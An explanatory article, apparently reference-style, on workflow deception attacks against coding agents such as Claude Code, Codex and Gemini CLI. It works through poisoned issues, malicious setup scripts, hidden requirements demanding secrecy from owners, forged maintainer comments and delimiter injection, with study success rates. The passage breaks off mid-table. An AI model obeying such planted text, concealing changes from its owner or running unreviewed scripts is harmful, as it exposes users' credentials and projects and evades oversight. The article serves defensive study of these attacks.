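# Workflow deception attacks on coding agents

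## What is a workflow deception attack on a coding agent?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code, runs commands and uses other tools to carry out a software task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot. A developer describes a job, such as fixing a bug, in ordinary language, and the agent does it in many small steps, often with nobody watching each one. The agent relies on text about the job that other people and programs have produced, such as bug reports, setup guides, review notes and error messages.

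A workflow deception attack gives a coding agent false information about its task, the source of an instruction or the state of the work, so that the agent acts against its user's goal. The agent's behavior can look entirely normal, because it is doing what a diligent programmer would do if the information were true.

### How a coding agent works

Earlier programming assistants completed a line of code or suggested a comment. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a security analysis of eight coding agents, distinguishes agents from these assistants by their autonomy, since an agent takes a high-level instruction and carries out a multi-step task without human intervention.

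The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. The software around it, known as the harness, supplies the tools, the permissions and the material that the model reads. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two work together in OpenAI's Codex:

1. The user types a request. The harness combines it with standing instructions and a list of the tools on offer.
2. The model reads all of this and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to do something such as open a file or run a command.
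3. The harness carries out the tool call and appends the result to the text.
4. The model reads the longer text and chooses its next step. The cycle repeats until the model stops asking for tools and writes a closing message to the user.

The context is all the text the model receives as input when it chooses its next step. It grows with every turn of the cycle, and the user's words soon make up very little of it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". Claude Code might then run the tests, read the error output, find, read and edit the relevant source files, and run the tests again. Apart from the user's four words, everything the model uses to choose its next step came from the project's files or from running software.

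This has two consequences for security. First, each result informs the next step, so a false statement that enters the context early can affect much of what follows. Second, the agent can act on a mistaken belief. Claude Code can run any command its user could run from the command line, and Bolin notes that a software agent's main product is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, rather than its closing message. A coding agent that believes a false claim may therefore change files, contact a server or hand over a password, while a chatbot would give a wrong answer.

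### Where the agent's information comes from

Much of the world's software development happens on code-hosting sites, of which GitHub is the best known. A project there has a repository, which holds its files and a history of every change to them. The project's maintainers decide what goes into it, and other people take part mostly by writing to the maintainers.

An issue is a bug report or request on the project's page. GitHub's *About issues* lists ideas, feedback, tasks and bugs as things people track with issues. On a public project, anyone with an account can often open one. A pull request is a proposed change to the code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, it includes a description, comments, reviews, the results of automated checks and the exact lines that would change. If the reviews and required checks are satisfactory, a maintainer can merge the pull request, making the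 change part of the project.

The automated checks are part of continuous integration (CI), the practice of running jobs that test or process a project when certain events occur. A CI job can build and test every new pull request. It can also start when somebody opens an issue, for example to add a label, as GitHub explains in the introduction to its CI service. So a stranger may start a program inside the project's own systems by filing a bug report.

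Maintainers write a README to introduce a project to people and an instruction file to introduce it to agents. AGENTS.md, an open format for instruction files used by more than 60,000 open-source projects, gives maintainers a fixed place to list setup steps, tests and coding conventions. An agent will try to run the listed tests and fix any failures before it finishes. If two AGENTS.md files conflict, the one closest to the edited code takes precedence, and the user's explicit instructions in the chat override both.

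Agents now do several jobs on software projects that people used to do. Nakibly and Babo (2026) distinguish four roles in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, a large survey of text on GitHub. Triage agents label, sort or deduplicate new issues. Review agents comment on pull requests and may approve them. CI agents run inside automated jobs, with access to a command line and often to the project's secrets. Coding agents, in the survey's narrower sense, read issues and files to write changes to the project. Projects commonly give all four kinds a token, a digital key that lets software act on the repository, and many of these agents start work on an event that any account can trigger.

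Who can deceive whom depends on who writes a piece of text and whose agent reads it. Maintainers write a project's README, and visitors' agents read it, for instance when a developer at another company asks an assistant to add the project's library to a product. A lie in a README therefore harms visitors, and it requires a maintainer who is willing to attack the project's own users. Anyone with a free account can write issues, comments and pull requests, which the maintainers' own agents read, so a lie there harms the project. Nakibly and Babo expected attacks to concentrate in this second setting, though attacks turned out to be rare overall.

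Instruction files fall somewhere between the two. Maintainers control them, so an outsider must persuade a maintainer to merge any change to the copy on the project's page. But both the maintainers' agents and the visitors' agents may read them.

### What the attacker lies about

The attacker may misstate what the agent's task is or what it requires. In July 2026, somebody opened an issue on the Gemini CLI project that looked to a human reader like an ordinary bug report. Nakibly and Babo found that it contained hidden text addressed to the project's triage agent and describing the agent as operating in a "maintenance verification mode". The attacker invented this mode as a pretext for getting the agent to expose the project's access token.

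The attacker may instead lie about who is speaking. An agent that would disregard a stranger's advice to run an unfamiliar program has more reason to follow that advice if it comes from a maintainer, so the attacker tries to pass off their own advice as a maintainer's. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this against Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, using an issue comment that the agents took to be a maintainer's.

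Finally, the attacker may lie about what has already happened by fabricating the record of a test, a review or an approval. One attack in *Trojan Horse* (2026) places harmful code in a part of the project labelled as security software, beside an invented audit log that makes the code look already reviewed and approved. The attacker also lies about purpose by presenting the theft of data as a routine transfer to an outside monitoring service. When the agent runs the program to verify its own, unrelated repair, the harmful code sends the data off the machine, the program starts up normally, and the agent concludes that the job is finished.

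As this case suggests, attackers can combine the three. Distinguishing them is still useful because an agent needs different evidence to detect each one. It can often test a claim about the task by reading the code. To check who wrote a comment, it needs the hosting site's own record of authorship, because the code doesn't contain that information. It needs to confirm a claimed review in the system where the review would have taken place, since anyone who can add files to a project can add one that looks like a log.

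### An example: the failing date test

In this simple, invented example, a company sells subscriptions and has a test that checks whether its software calculates renewal dates correctly. The test has begun to fail because the code uses local time, while the test expects universal time. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the failing date test and points it to an issue that describes the problem.

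A stranger wrote that issue. Most of it is accurate. It names the right test and describes the failure correctly. But the stranger has added one false sentence, to the effect that the test compares its results with real customer records and therefore needs production credentials in order to pass. (Production credentials are the passwords and keys to the live system, the one that serves actual customers.)

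The user wants a correct date calculation and a passing test, neither of which involves the live system. The false premise is that the test cannot pass without access to that system.

The agent's next inferences look reasonable. It runs the test, which fails as the stranger predicted in the issue, and this makes the rest of the issue somewhat more believable. Some tests do need a database, and the agent can read the configuration file that contains the credentials, so it loads them and runs the test again.

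The harm begins here, whether or not the test passes, because a test process now has the keys to the live system. If any of the tests create or delete records, those records may be real. The keys may also end up in a log or proposed change that outsiders can read, and the stranger only has to wait for them to appear. The agent may well find and correct the time-zone error and truthfully report that the test now passes, giving the developer exactly what they asked for.

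The stranger wrote a false sentence of a kind that appears in plenty of honest setup guides. It doesn't give the agent an order, tell it to ignore earlier instructions, or include a suspicious command. Opening the test reveals that the sentence is false, because the test never contacts a database. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that for a filter for malicious text, catching a well-developed attack is the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

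A harness may let the user step in. Claude Code, for example, has a manual mode in which it asks for approval before every file edit and shell command, and an automatic mode in which a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Either mode could stop the agent in this example. But an approval request only helps if the person reading it notices that a date calculation shouldn't need production keys, and the stranger's sentence gives that person a reason to think it might.

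The stranger could also get the same result by lying about who is speaking, for example by making the sentence appear to come from the project's lead maintainer. Or they could lie about what has already happened, for example by adding a note that the security team last week approved the use of these credentials for testing.

### How the term relates to prompt injection

"Workflow deception" is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term. Researchers classify most of the cases it covers as indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker steers a model through content it reads during a task instead of through the user's request. Choi and colleagues trace the problem to the way agents assemble their context. Traditional software strictly separates code from data, but an agent's context mixes instructions with everything the agent has retrieved, and nothing enforces a boundary between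 them. Harnesses attach labels, but the model still has to weigh the content itself. In Codex, according to Bolin, each item in the initial prompt has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have, with the system's instructions at the top.

Workflow deception overlaps with prompt injection, but some prompt injections involve hardly any deception. OpenAI says early attackers could simply edit a Wikipedia article to include direct instructions for any AI agent that visited the page, and models would often follow them. As models became less vulnerable to this, attackers turned to social engineering, which means manipulating people (and now models) with plausible stories. OpenAI gives the example of an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It read like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting and claimed that the recipient's AI assistant already had full authorization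 to retrieve and submit employee data. In testing, the attack worked half the time with one particular user request. The target was an assistant reading email, not a coding agent, but workflow deception also relies on a false account of the work and what the agent is permitted to do.

Some workflow deception is direct rather than indirect prompt injection. Lee and colleagues classify a malicious instruction file as direct because the harness inserts such files into every request it sends to the model. They treat ordinary file contents, web pages and material from Git, which tracks changes to code, as indirect. The label makes little practical difference to the user, since somebody else's false statement has entered the context either way.

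Within indirect prompt injection, Choi and colleagues separate two categories according to what the model mistakes the attacker's text for. In instruction injection, the model takes outside text for an instruction. A comment orders the agent to send a file somewhere, and the agent abandons the user's task and carries out the attacker's. In agent data injection, the model takes outside text for data it has reason to trust, such as the name of a comment's author or the result of a tool call. The agent continues with the user's task, but on false facts. Suppose a developer tells an agent to follow the maintainer's advice on an issue. An agent that then follows a stranger's advice, because the stranger's comment seemed to carry the maintainer's name, is obeying the developer as best it can. Defences that look for smuggled orders can miss this entirely, since the only order the agent followed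 came from its user. (The formal account of how outside text comes to pass for trusted data needs more room than this.)

The date test does not fit neatly into either category, because the stranger gave no order and the agent did not have to mistake the stranger for someone else. The agent could have known that an outsider wrote the issue and still believed the sentence, because bug reports are usually written in good faith and usually contain useful information. This form is arguably the hardest to rule out, since an agent that refused to believe anything in an issue could not fix the bug it describes.

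### When the user is the deceiver

In all of these cases, the user is the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines a prompt injection as coming from a third party, who is neither the user nor the AI. Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it tries to make another party's agent act against that party's interests, so a project owner who plants a payload to test their own system is not attacking anyone.

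Users can also deceive their own agents, usually to get help that the model would otherwise refuse. This is commonly called jailbreaking. It can use the same working materials as workflow deception, and the two are easy to confuse.

*Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (Kumar and Maple, July 2026) tested 204 harmful requests from three public collections on four models through GitHub Copilot, which gave 816 trials for each way of asking. When Kumar and Maple made the requests directly, or with only a thin layer of programming around them, the models produced harmful content in 8 of the 816 trials. When they spread the same requests over an ordinary-looking coding workflow, the models produced it in all 816, and two expert evaluators confirmed every case. The result shows that a model's refusals in conversation are a poor guide to its behaviour during a programming job, but it comes from one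 scripted workflow in one product, so it does not establish a general rate. The adversary in this study was the person operating the agent, so the user was not deceived. The study explicitly excluded instructions arriving through outside documents or tool results.

The best-known real case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. In both of Anthropic's accounts, the operators falsely told Claude that the work was defensive security testing. According to the full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), they claimed to be employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms, but according to the shorter summary of the same title, they told Claude that it was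 an employee of such a firm. They also divided the campaign into small technical tasks, each of which appeared legitimate on its own.

These were lies about the task and about who was speaking, and the full report describes them as social engineering of the model. The difference is that the operators of GTG-1002 told the lies themselves and got what they wanted from the agent, while the victims were the organisations they broke into. A developer can protect an agent's user by tracking which text came from outsiders and giving it less authority. That does nothing against a dishonest user, because the user's false statements arrive through the channel the agent has most reason to obey.

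## How can a false task description lead an agent to do harm?

When a developer just tells an agent to fix an issue, the agent has to take the details from the issue, which describes the bug, often suggests a cause and sometimes proposes a remedy. Whoever wrote the issue therefore decides part of what the agent will build. Similarly, when a developer asks an agent to get an unfamiliar project running, the agent takes the details from the project's setup guide. In both cases, the developer has given the agent somebody else's text as its specification (the statement of what the finished work must do).

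A false requirement doesn't have to look like an order to disobey the user. Suppose an outsider files an issue that reports a crash and adds that the fix should record more information in the program's log. The user said nothing about logs, so an agent that checks whether the issue conflicts with the user's wishes won't find a conflict. But the issue falsely implies that the extra logging is part of the job and is safe.

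The harness can reinforce the mistake. In *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2026) reproduce a prompt from one of the harnesses they attacked. The prompt has a field for the task description, and standing instructions below it tell the agent to make the changes needed to meet the requirements in that field. The attacker's sentences are inside the field, directly after the real bug report, so the model receives both as requirements.

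### Bad advice attached to a real bug

Peng and colleagues asked whether a bug report could lead an agent to write what they call a functionally correct yet vulnerable patch. Such a patch, or set of code changes, fixes the reported bug and passes all the project's tests but introduces a security flaw. In one of their examples, a patched login page handles logins correctly but also writes each user's name and password to the log.

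Peng and colleagues' method, FCV-Attack, assumes that the attacker can post or edit the text of an issue but has no access to the model's internals, the harness or the machine on which the agent runs. The attacker also gets only one attempt, because posting many similar issues might attract attention. The researchers added a few lines of advice to each genuine bug report that would introduce a particular flaw if the agent followed it. They gave a legitimate-sounding reason for the advice, such as easier debugging or faster prototyping.

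The researchers tested three harnesses (mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent and OpenHands) with four models each (Qwen3-Coder, Kimi K2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4), for 12 combinations in all. The bugs came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real GitHub issues with tests that show whether a fix works. An attack succeeded only if the patch fixed the bug, passed every test and contained the intended flaw. The flaws came from four classes in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The ranges below run from the least affected combination to the most affected.

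| Flaw | What it means | Success rate with the bad advice | Rate of the same flaw without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information exposure (CWE-538) | The program puts secrets in a file, such as a log, that the wrong people can read | 15.0–56.3% | 0–5.6% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | A web page runs code that a visitor typed in | 0–27.4% | 0–1.1% |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | The program executes text from outside as code | 0–13.8% | 0–3.2% |
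| SQL injection (CWE-89) | Text from outside can change a database query | 0–2.8% | 0–2.2% |

Each success rate is the share of attacked bugs that the agent still fixed, multiplied by the share of those fixes that contained the flaw. With SWE-agent and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, 91.5% of the patches written under the logging advice worked, and 61.5% of the working patches exposed information, which gives the highest rate in the table, 56.3%. If any of the four flaws counts, the highest rate is 62.9%.

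Bad advice seems to work best when it resembles good practice. Programmers add log lines all the time, and agents often do so unprompted when debugging, but models have learned to avoid executing outside text as code. The contrast is clearest in Claude Sonnet 4, which followed the logging advice in more than half of the trials with every harness, while the attack's success rate for the other three flaws never exceeded 2.8%. The SQL injection advice had so little effect that several combinations produced the flaw less often under attack than without it.

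Peng and colleagues suggest that models which follow instructions well may be easier to attack in this way, since the attacks succeeded most often against Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini, averaging about 14% each. Claude's average is somewhat misleading because nearly all of it comes from logging. Claude seems to have accepted advice unless it recognised the danger.

In each successful attack, the user wanted a bug fixed and got a fix, but the task description falsely claimed that some extra lines were sound engineering, and the agent included them in the patch. Rerunning the tests would not have exposed the flaw, because tests mostly check that a program does what it should and rarely check that it does nothing else. A reviewer could have found it by checking whether the bug required each changed line. For example, fixing a crash on malformed input doesn't require a new log entry, and a reviewer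 should question any new log entry that contains user data, whatever the issue says.

Reading the agent's patch would have been more useful than watching it work. In a further experiment, Peng and colleagues recorded an agent's steps on a clean issue, inserted the bad advice at the start, and replayed the clean steps up to the moment when the agent writes its patch, so every visible step before the patch was harmless. With Kimi K2, the logging attack still succeeded in 47.5% of trials, compared with 54.2% when the agent ran normally. Peng and colleagues attribute this to traces of the advice in the model's stored internal state, although they did not examine that state directly. The advice was still in the context when the model wrote the patch, which may be enough to explain the result. Adding a general security reminder to the agent's standing instructions lowered Kimi K2's rate a little,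 from 54.2% to 43.3%.

These figures call for caution, partly because Peng and colleagues tested each combination only on bugs it could already solve, which left as few as 54 bugs for some combinations. Qwen3-Coder, one of the models under test, also judged whether each patch was vulnerable. *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025), a competing study, objects that FCV-Attack does not guarantee that an attacker could exploit the planted code. The objection is fair for logging in particular, because a line that logs a variable does damage only if the variable holds something secret and the wrong person can read the log. The 56.3% is best understood as how often an agent followed a stranger's bad advice while doing its job properly, not how often an attacker would have got in.

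Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025), an earlier demonstration of the same idea, used a helpful-looking issue to make GitHub's Copilot agent insert a backdoor, a concealed way into the software, after a maintainer assigned it the issue. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark of 750 such issues, made by rewriting 150 real ones with five types of attack.

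### Setup instructions with a harmful step

If a poisoned bug report leads an agent to write harmful code, the code does no damage until somebody merges and runs it. Malicious setup instructions can do harm much sooner, because the agent follows them by running programs on the user's machine.

In June 2026, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, described a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's network for research into AI security flaws. The developer wanted to try out a project they had just downloaded, and asked Claude Code to get it running. The rest happened without further input from the developer:

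1. Claude Code read the project's setup notes and installed the packages they listed.
2. It tried to use the program, which stopped with an error because nobody had initialised it. The message named the command that would do so.
3. Claude Code ran that command, which the setup notes also described as a required step.
4. The command started a script, which fetched a value from an internet record under the attacker's control and executed it.
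5. The value opened a connection that gave the attacker a command line on the developer's machine, with all of the developer's privileges.

Most of what the agent read was true. The program did need initialising, because it was designed to fail otherwise, and the command in the error message did fix the error. The false claim was that initialising the program was only a matter of configuration. Claude Code faced a routine error with a documented fix, rather than a decision about whether to give a stranger access, and false guidance in an error message can be persuasive for that reason.

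The attacker could now read any passwords and keys in the developer's environment and leave a way to return. The developer saw two lines of output, reporting that the setup had started and that the environment was ready. The attacker could also change the fetched value at any time without touching the project's files, so someone who scanned the project one day would learn little about what it would do the next.

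Hall and Engelbrecht stress that the repository contained no malicious code, and that neither a code reviewer nor the agent could have seen the harmful instruction in advance. That is true of the instruction, but it somewhat overstates how well the attack was hidden. The script that fetched and executed the value was an ordinary file in the project. Anyone who opened it could have seen that it let an outside party run anything on the machine, though not what that party intended. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show the user what a setup command will run, including the contents of any script it starts and anything that script fetches, which would have revealed this risk. They also advise developers to treat setup instructions in unfamiliar projects as untrusted code, whatever their agent recommends.

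The demonstration proves that the chain of events is possible, but it gives no success rate, so it doesn't show how often an agent would open the script before running it. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this from a different kind of agent, which operates a desktop computer by looking at screenshots. Its benchmark, OS-Blind, has 300 tasks in which the user's request is harmless and the danger comes from the surroundings or the result.

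Thirteen of these tasks are labeled code injection, and the published examples closely resemble the 0DIN case. In one, the user asks the agent to set up a data-processing project by following its README. The README describes a script as the dependency installer, but the script also sends the project's files to a remote server. In another, the setup script for a price tracker installs persistent remote access disguised as a health monitor. In both, the user wanted a working project, the README misdescribed a script, and the agent ran it.

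Ding and colleagues gave each agent three attempts at every task and counted the attack as successful if any attempt caused harm. The attack succeeded in 10 of the 13 tasks with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 9 with Claude 4.5 Opus. The sample is small, and the rate for a single attempt could be lower. Still, Opus did worst on code injection among the eight categories in which the agent's own actions caused the harm.

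Ding and colleagues reviewed the records of what the agents had done and found that both models failed because they had read the README and run the scripts without ever opening them. They call this an inspection failure because the agent never looked at the evidence, as opposed to looking at it and misjudging it.

In a separate task, Opus did inspect the script before acting. The user had asked for a script from an email attachment that would change the appearance of the command line, and Opus read it, saw that it stole keys and passwords, and refused to run it. Across all the tasks involving this kind of malware, attacks on Opus succeeded 28.1% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the README tasks. Ding and colleagues suggest that Opus inspects a suspicious standalone file but not a script inside a professional-looking project with a well-written README. If so, the README both gives the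 agent false instructions and makes it less likely to read the script, which in these tasks would have revealed that the instructions were false.

A README can also contain instructions for an agent to act without the user's approval. In their survey of hidden text on GitHub, Nakibly and Babo found a real project, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, whose README instructed coding agents to run the entire sequence of downloading, launching and training without asking the user for confirmation. They counted it as an attack on visitors' agents.

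### A feature request with a concealed benefit

Kings_Herald is a small game bot for Discord, a chat service. The bot files users' feature requests as GitHub issues, and the owner has a coding agent implement them. In September 2026, somebody requested a new command. Nakibly and Babo discovered that the issue also contained a requirement that GitHub's page did not display to human readers. The game was to award the requester a million points every time anyone used the command. The requester also asked the agent to keep this secret during review, saying it was a surprise, and to disguise the name in the code if necessary.

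The owner wanted features that players would enjoy. The false part was the suggestion that the award belonged to such a feature and that the owner would be happy not to know about it. An agent could write the command without technical flaws, pass every test and do exactly what the issue specified, and still produce a cheat. Nakibly and Babo write that the attack needs "only an agent that treats a user's request as a specification".

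Whether the owner's agent built the command is unknown. Nakibly and Babo tested five models on the attacks they had found, using simulated tools, and none of the models carried out this one. But each model gave only one response per attack, and writing a new feature takes many steps, so this test is weak evidence that the agent in Kings_Herald would have declined.

Comparing the raw text of the issue with the page a person sees would have exposed the extra requirement. But hidden text does not prove bad intent. Nakibly and Babo also found plans that developers had written for an agent and deliberately hidden from human reviewers, including one in a pull request to pandas-stubs, a project that supports a popular data-analysis library. They consider these plans benign but note that they accustom people to humans and agents reading different documents when they review the same change.

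The demand for secrecy is a better warning sign than the hidden text. A human reviewer may have no interest in a plan for splitting up a pull request, but the requester in Kings_Herald wanted to hide the finished code's behaviour from the person who would be responsible for it. Honest requirements don't need such secrecy, so an agent can recognise the problem from the text alone, which it could not easily do with the logging advice. The agent could also have exposed the scheme by accident if its closing message to the owner had listed every requirement it implemented.

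A self-serving requirement can also concern the agent's own actions instead of the finished code. Nakibly and Babo describe an account that filed the same issue, again with hidden text, in eleven of its own repositories. The issue required any agent that took on the work to mark all of the account's repositories as favourites, follow the account and copy the project before fixing the bug. The false claim is that these favours are part of the repair. An agent could have rejected them by asking what they had to do with the bug.

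### Would a careful person have been fooled too?

A reasonable objection is that people fall for the same tricks. Developers regularly run setup scripts they haven't read, and plenty of bad advice from colleagues' bug reports has ended up in software. If a careful programmer would have made the same mistake, the attack may reveal more about software development than about agents.

The objection is hard to settle, because neither Peng and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues gave the same tasks to human programmers for comparison. It is strong for the 0DIN demonstration, where a person following the setup notes would have met the same error, run the same command and lost the same passwords. It is much weaker for Kings_Herald, because a programmer who read a customer's request for a secret million points would probably mention it to the owner, or at least wonder whether the owner knew.

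Even when a false description would also have fooled a person, delegating the task to an agent can make the attack harder to notice. Someone who installs a project by hand sees every step and also knows where they found the project, how much they trust the source and which passwords are on the machine. When an agent does the work, the agent sees the steps but the user has most of that background knowledge. The developer in the 0DIN case might have become suspicious on seeing a script fetch something from an unfamiliar address, but saw only a message that the environment was ready.

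The agent also acts immediately, with the user's privileges. A stranger's suggestion in a bug report used to wait until a maintainer had read it and decided whether to write the code. An agent can turn it into a finished patch before any maintainer has considered the suggestion. The maintainer can still review the patch, but may well be less suspicious of it than of one the stranger had submitted, because it comes from the maintainer's own tool and passes all the tests.

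Hall and Engelbrecht point out that a single link in a job posting or tutorial could reach everyone who opens the project with Claude Code. Copies of the same model are likely to make similar mistakes, so an attacker who has found wording that works can expect to reuse it. A trick that works on one tired developer may fail on a more cautious one.

Agents do have one advantage over people, who skip reading setup scripts because it is tedious. An agent can read a few hundred lines in seconds. Opus's handling of the emailed script shows that a model can spot the theft when it looks, so a harness that made it read scripts before running them would remove much of the excuse people have for not checking. This would help least when the false advice is technically plausible, as with logging, or when the script fetches the harmful part from outside only as it runs.

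Users can limit the damage a deceived coding agent does by restricting what it can access, just as an employer doesn't give every employee every key. For instance, they can try out an unfamiliar project on a separate machine that holds no passwords. The attacker in the 0DIN demonstration would still have obtained a command line on such a machine, but would have found none of the developer's credentials.

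## How can an outsider's text pass for a maintainer's instruction?

In the previous section, agents followed strangers' advice because bug reports and setup guides are usually honest. A stranger can ask for much more if the agent mistakes them for a maintainer. Maintainers instruct agents through automated job settings, issue comments and instruction files such as AGENTS.md. An attacker can try to imitate or exploit any of these.

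### Claiming to be in charge

The easiest method is to claim authority outright. In the Gemini CLI issue with the invented maintenance mode, Nakibly and Babo found that the attacker had presented the hidden text as an official system notice and addressed the agent by its actual job, finding duplicate issues. The attacker then told the agent that its only task for now was to verify the system's integrity, a supposed check that would have exposed the project's access token.

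The attacker also used the real name of the tool the agent uses to run commands. Such names appear only in a project's workflow definitions, the files that configure its automated jobs, so the attacker must have read those files. Nakibly and Babo found the same kind of preparation in 9 of the 43 attacks they identified in issues and pull requests. Knowing these details makes a claim of authority more convincing but doesn't prove it, because anyone can read a public project's workflow definitions.

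In August 2026, somebody used a plainer disguise on the JavaScript version of the Azure SDK, Microsoft's toolkit for writing programs that use its cloud services. Three issues contained a fake triage runbook (a runbook lists the steps staff follow in routine operations). The attacker wanted the triage agent to change the labels on another pull request and conceal the change. Triage agents ordinarily change labels, so the action would not look out of place. The runbook falsely suggested that the project's maintainers had written the procedure. As in Kings_Herald, the demand for concealment was the best clue that someone else had written it.

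Other attackers made similar claims. One pretended to issue updated instructions to the Codex project's labelling agent. Another left a note for the triage agent of Microsoft's agent-framework project, claiming that somebody had already reviewed the issue and that the agent had to let it through.

In Nakibly and Babo's replay of the attacks, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, followed the fake runbook and the fake update to the Codex agent. It did not carry out the Gemini CLI attack, and the other four models carried out none of the attacks. A bare claim of authority can therefore still work on at least one current model, but the replay does not show how often it would work in a real project.

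How a message arrived is better evidence that it came from a maintainer than how official it sounds, since a stranger can write in any style. A genuine change to a triage agent's duties would normally come through the settings of its automated job, which outsiders cannot edit, rather than through a bug report. A harness that tracked how each message arrived could reject the maintenance mode and the runbook without judging whether either was plausible.

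Some projects send their agents instructions through issues. Nakibly and Babo found 1,519 hidden messages in 178 projects, addressed to the project's own agents or the software that runs them. In one system, an agent claims an issue by posting a hidden marker, so that other agents leave it alone. Anyone who can comment can type the same marker. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 markers that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a bypassed check. They saw no attack that copied a project's real markers. They did not examine whether the software that reads the markers checks who posted them, but they recommend that it should.

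### Forging a maintainer's comment

Suppose a developer runs into an error and finds an issue about it on a public project. Strangers sometimes post bad suggestions there, so the developer sensibly asks a coding agent to apply only the fix that the maintainer recommended. Choi and colleagues confirmed that coding agents generally respect this condition and refuse to run a command that an ordinary user suggested.

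The agent learns who wrote each comment from a tool that returns the comment's text with the author's name and role. GitHub supplies the name and role, so a stranger controls only the text of their own comment.

In Choi and colleagues' attack, the stranger formats part of that text to look like a separate comment, with a maintainer's name and role. The tool returns one comment, but the model reads it as two, the second by a maintainer. The fake comment recommends a command, and the agent runs it on the developer's machine. In the demonstration against Claude Code, the command installed a malicious package, and Claude Code reported that it was applying the maintainer's suggestion.

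The agent was still trying to obey its user. The developer's precaution helped the attacker, because an agent told to follow maintainers' instructions has a strong reason to act on a comment with a maintainer's name on it.

The agent's context already contained the evidence that would have exposed the forgery. GitHub had recorded the author correctly, and the tool had passed that record on without error. A short program that listed the comments and their authors would have found a single comment by a stranger, and the developer would have seen the same thing by opening the issue in a browser.

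### The formal difference between the two attacks

Choi and colleagues use a simple notation to distinguish this attack from a smuggled order. They divide everything the model receives into three parts:

- I is the instructions, which come from the harness's standing prompt and the user's request.
- D_T is trusted data, which the tool or the agent generates by its own logic. The author's name on a comment is an example.
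- D_U is untrusted data, which outsiders can write or influence, such as the text of a comment.

D_A is the attacker's text. The attacker can only place it within the untrusted data, which the researchers write as D_U ‖ D_A. If LLM(I, D) stands for the model's output, a successful instruction injection looks like this:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

A successful agent data injection looks like this:

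LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

The sign ≈ means that the two outputs are almost the same. The left side is identical in both lines because both attackers have the same access and put their text in the same place. The right side describes the model's mistake. In an instruction injection, the model behaves almost as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions. The fake runbook works this way if it succeeds. In an agent data injection, the model behaves almost as if the tool itself had supplied the attacker's text. The forged comment leaves the user's instructions unchanged, and the model is wrong only about who recommended the command.

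"Trusted" describes where data comes from, not whether it is true. If an attacker uses a stolen password to comment from a maintainer's account, the name on the comment is genuine trusted data, but the advice is malicious. The formulas also don't cover the date-test example, because a model that believes a sentence it knows came from a stranger has still correctly placed D_A in D_U.

The record of the agent's tool calls and their results is also trusted data, so an attacker can use the same technique to forge a tool's result, as the next section explains.

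Developers have trained models to ignore injected instructions, but that training does not seem to carry over to agent data injections. In simulated tasks involving email, banking and similar services, Choi and colleagues found that 0.2% of instruction injections and 49.1% of agent data injections succeeded against GPT-5.2 without added defences.

### Why a model misreads what a parser reads correctly

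A parser is a program that splits structured data into its parts by fixed rules. JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, uses punctuation marks called delimiters to show where each record and field begins and ends. If a comment contains the same punctuation, the tool adds an extra character, called an escape, so that the parser treats the punctuation as ordinary text. A correctly written parser will therefore always find the right number of comments, whatever a stranger writes in them.

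A language model has no such fixed rules. It receives the names, punctuation and comments as one stretch of text, and it has to infer from familiar patterns where one record stops and the next starts. It usually infers correctly, but it may mistake text for the start of a new record if the text looks enough like one, even when the escapes show that it isn't. A person could make the same mistake with a meeting transcript if one speaker's remarks contained a few lines laid out like the next speaker's turn.

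Choi and colleagues call the technique probabilistic delimiter injection. They contrast it with older attacks such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types punctuation into a form so that a database treats part of the entry as a command. A database follows fixed rules, so the attacker has to supply exactly the right character. Programmers can therefore protect the database by removing or escaping a short, known list of characters, but nobody can write such a list for a model.

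Two of the researchers' experiments support this explanation. In the first, they replaced the imitation punctuation with alternatives, some of which have no structural meaning in JSON. GPT-5.2 still accepted between 35.8% and 43.3% of the forgeries. In the second, they compared complete fake records with loose fake fields that did not form a valid record. Across six models, the complete records succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time and the loose fields 11.8% to 20.0%. The overall shape of a record seems to influence a model more than the exact punctuation does. The researchers inferred this from the models' answers, not from their internal workings.

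### How often models fall for it

The 31.3% to 43.3% figures come from a test of six models from late 2025, run outside any agent. Choi and colleagues wrote 157 test cases. In 112 of them, the model received JSON data from calendars, cloud drives, emails, GitHub issues, GitHub comments or reviews of academic papers. In the other 45, it received a text description of a web page. The researchers then asked a simple question, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events the calendar contained. An attack succeeded if the model answered with the attacker's false data.

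| Model | Attack success on JSON | Attack success on web pages | Correct answers on JSON with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.3% | 100.0% | 83.0% |
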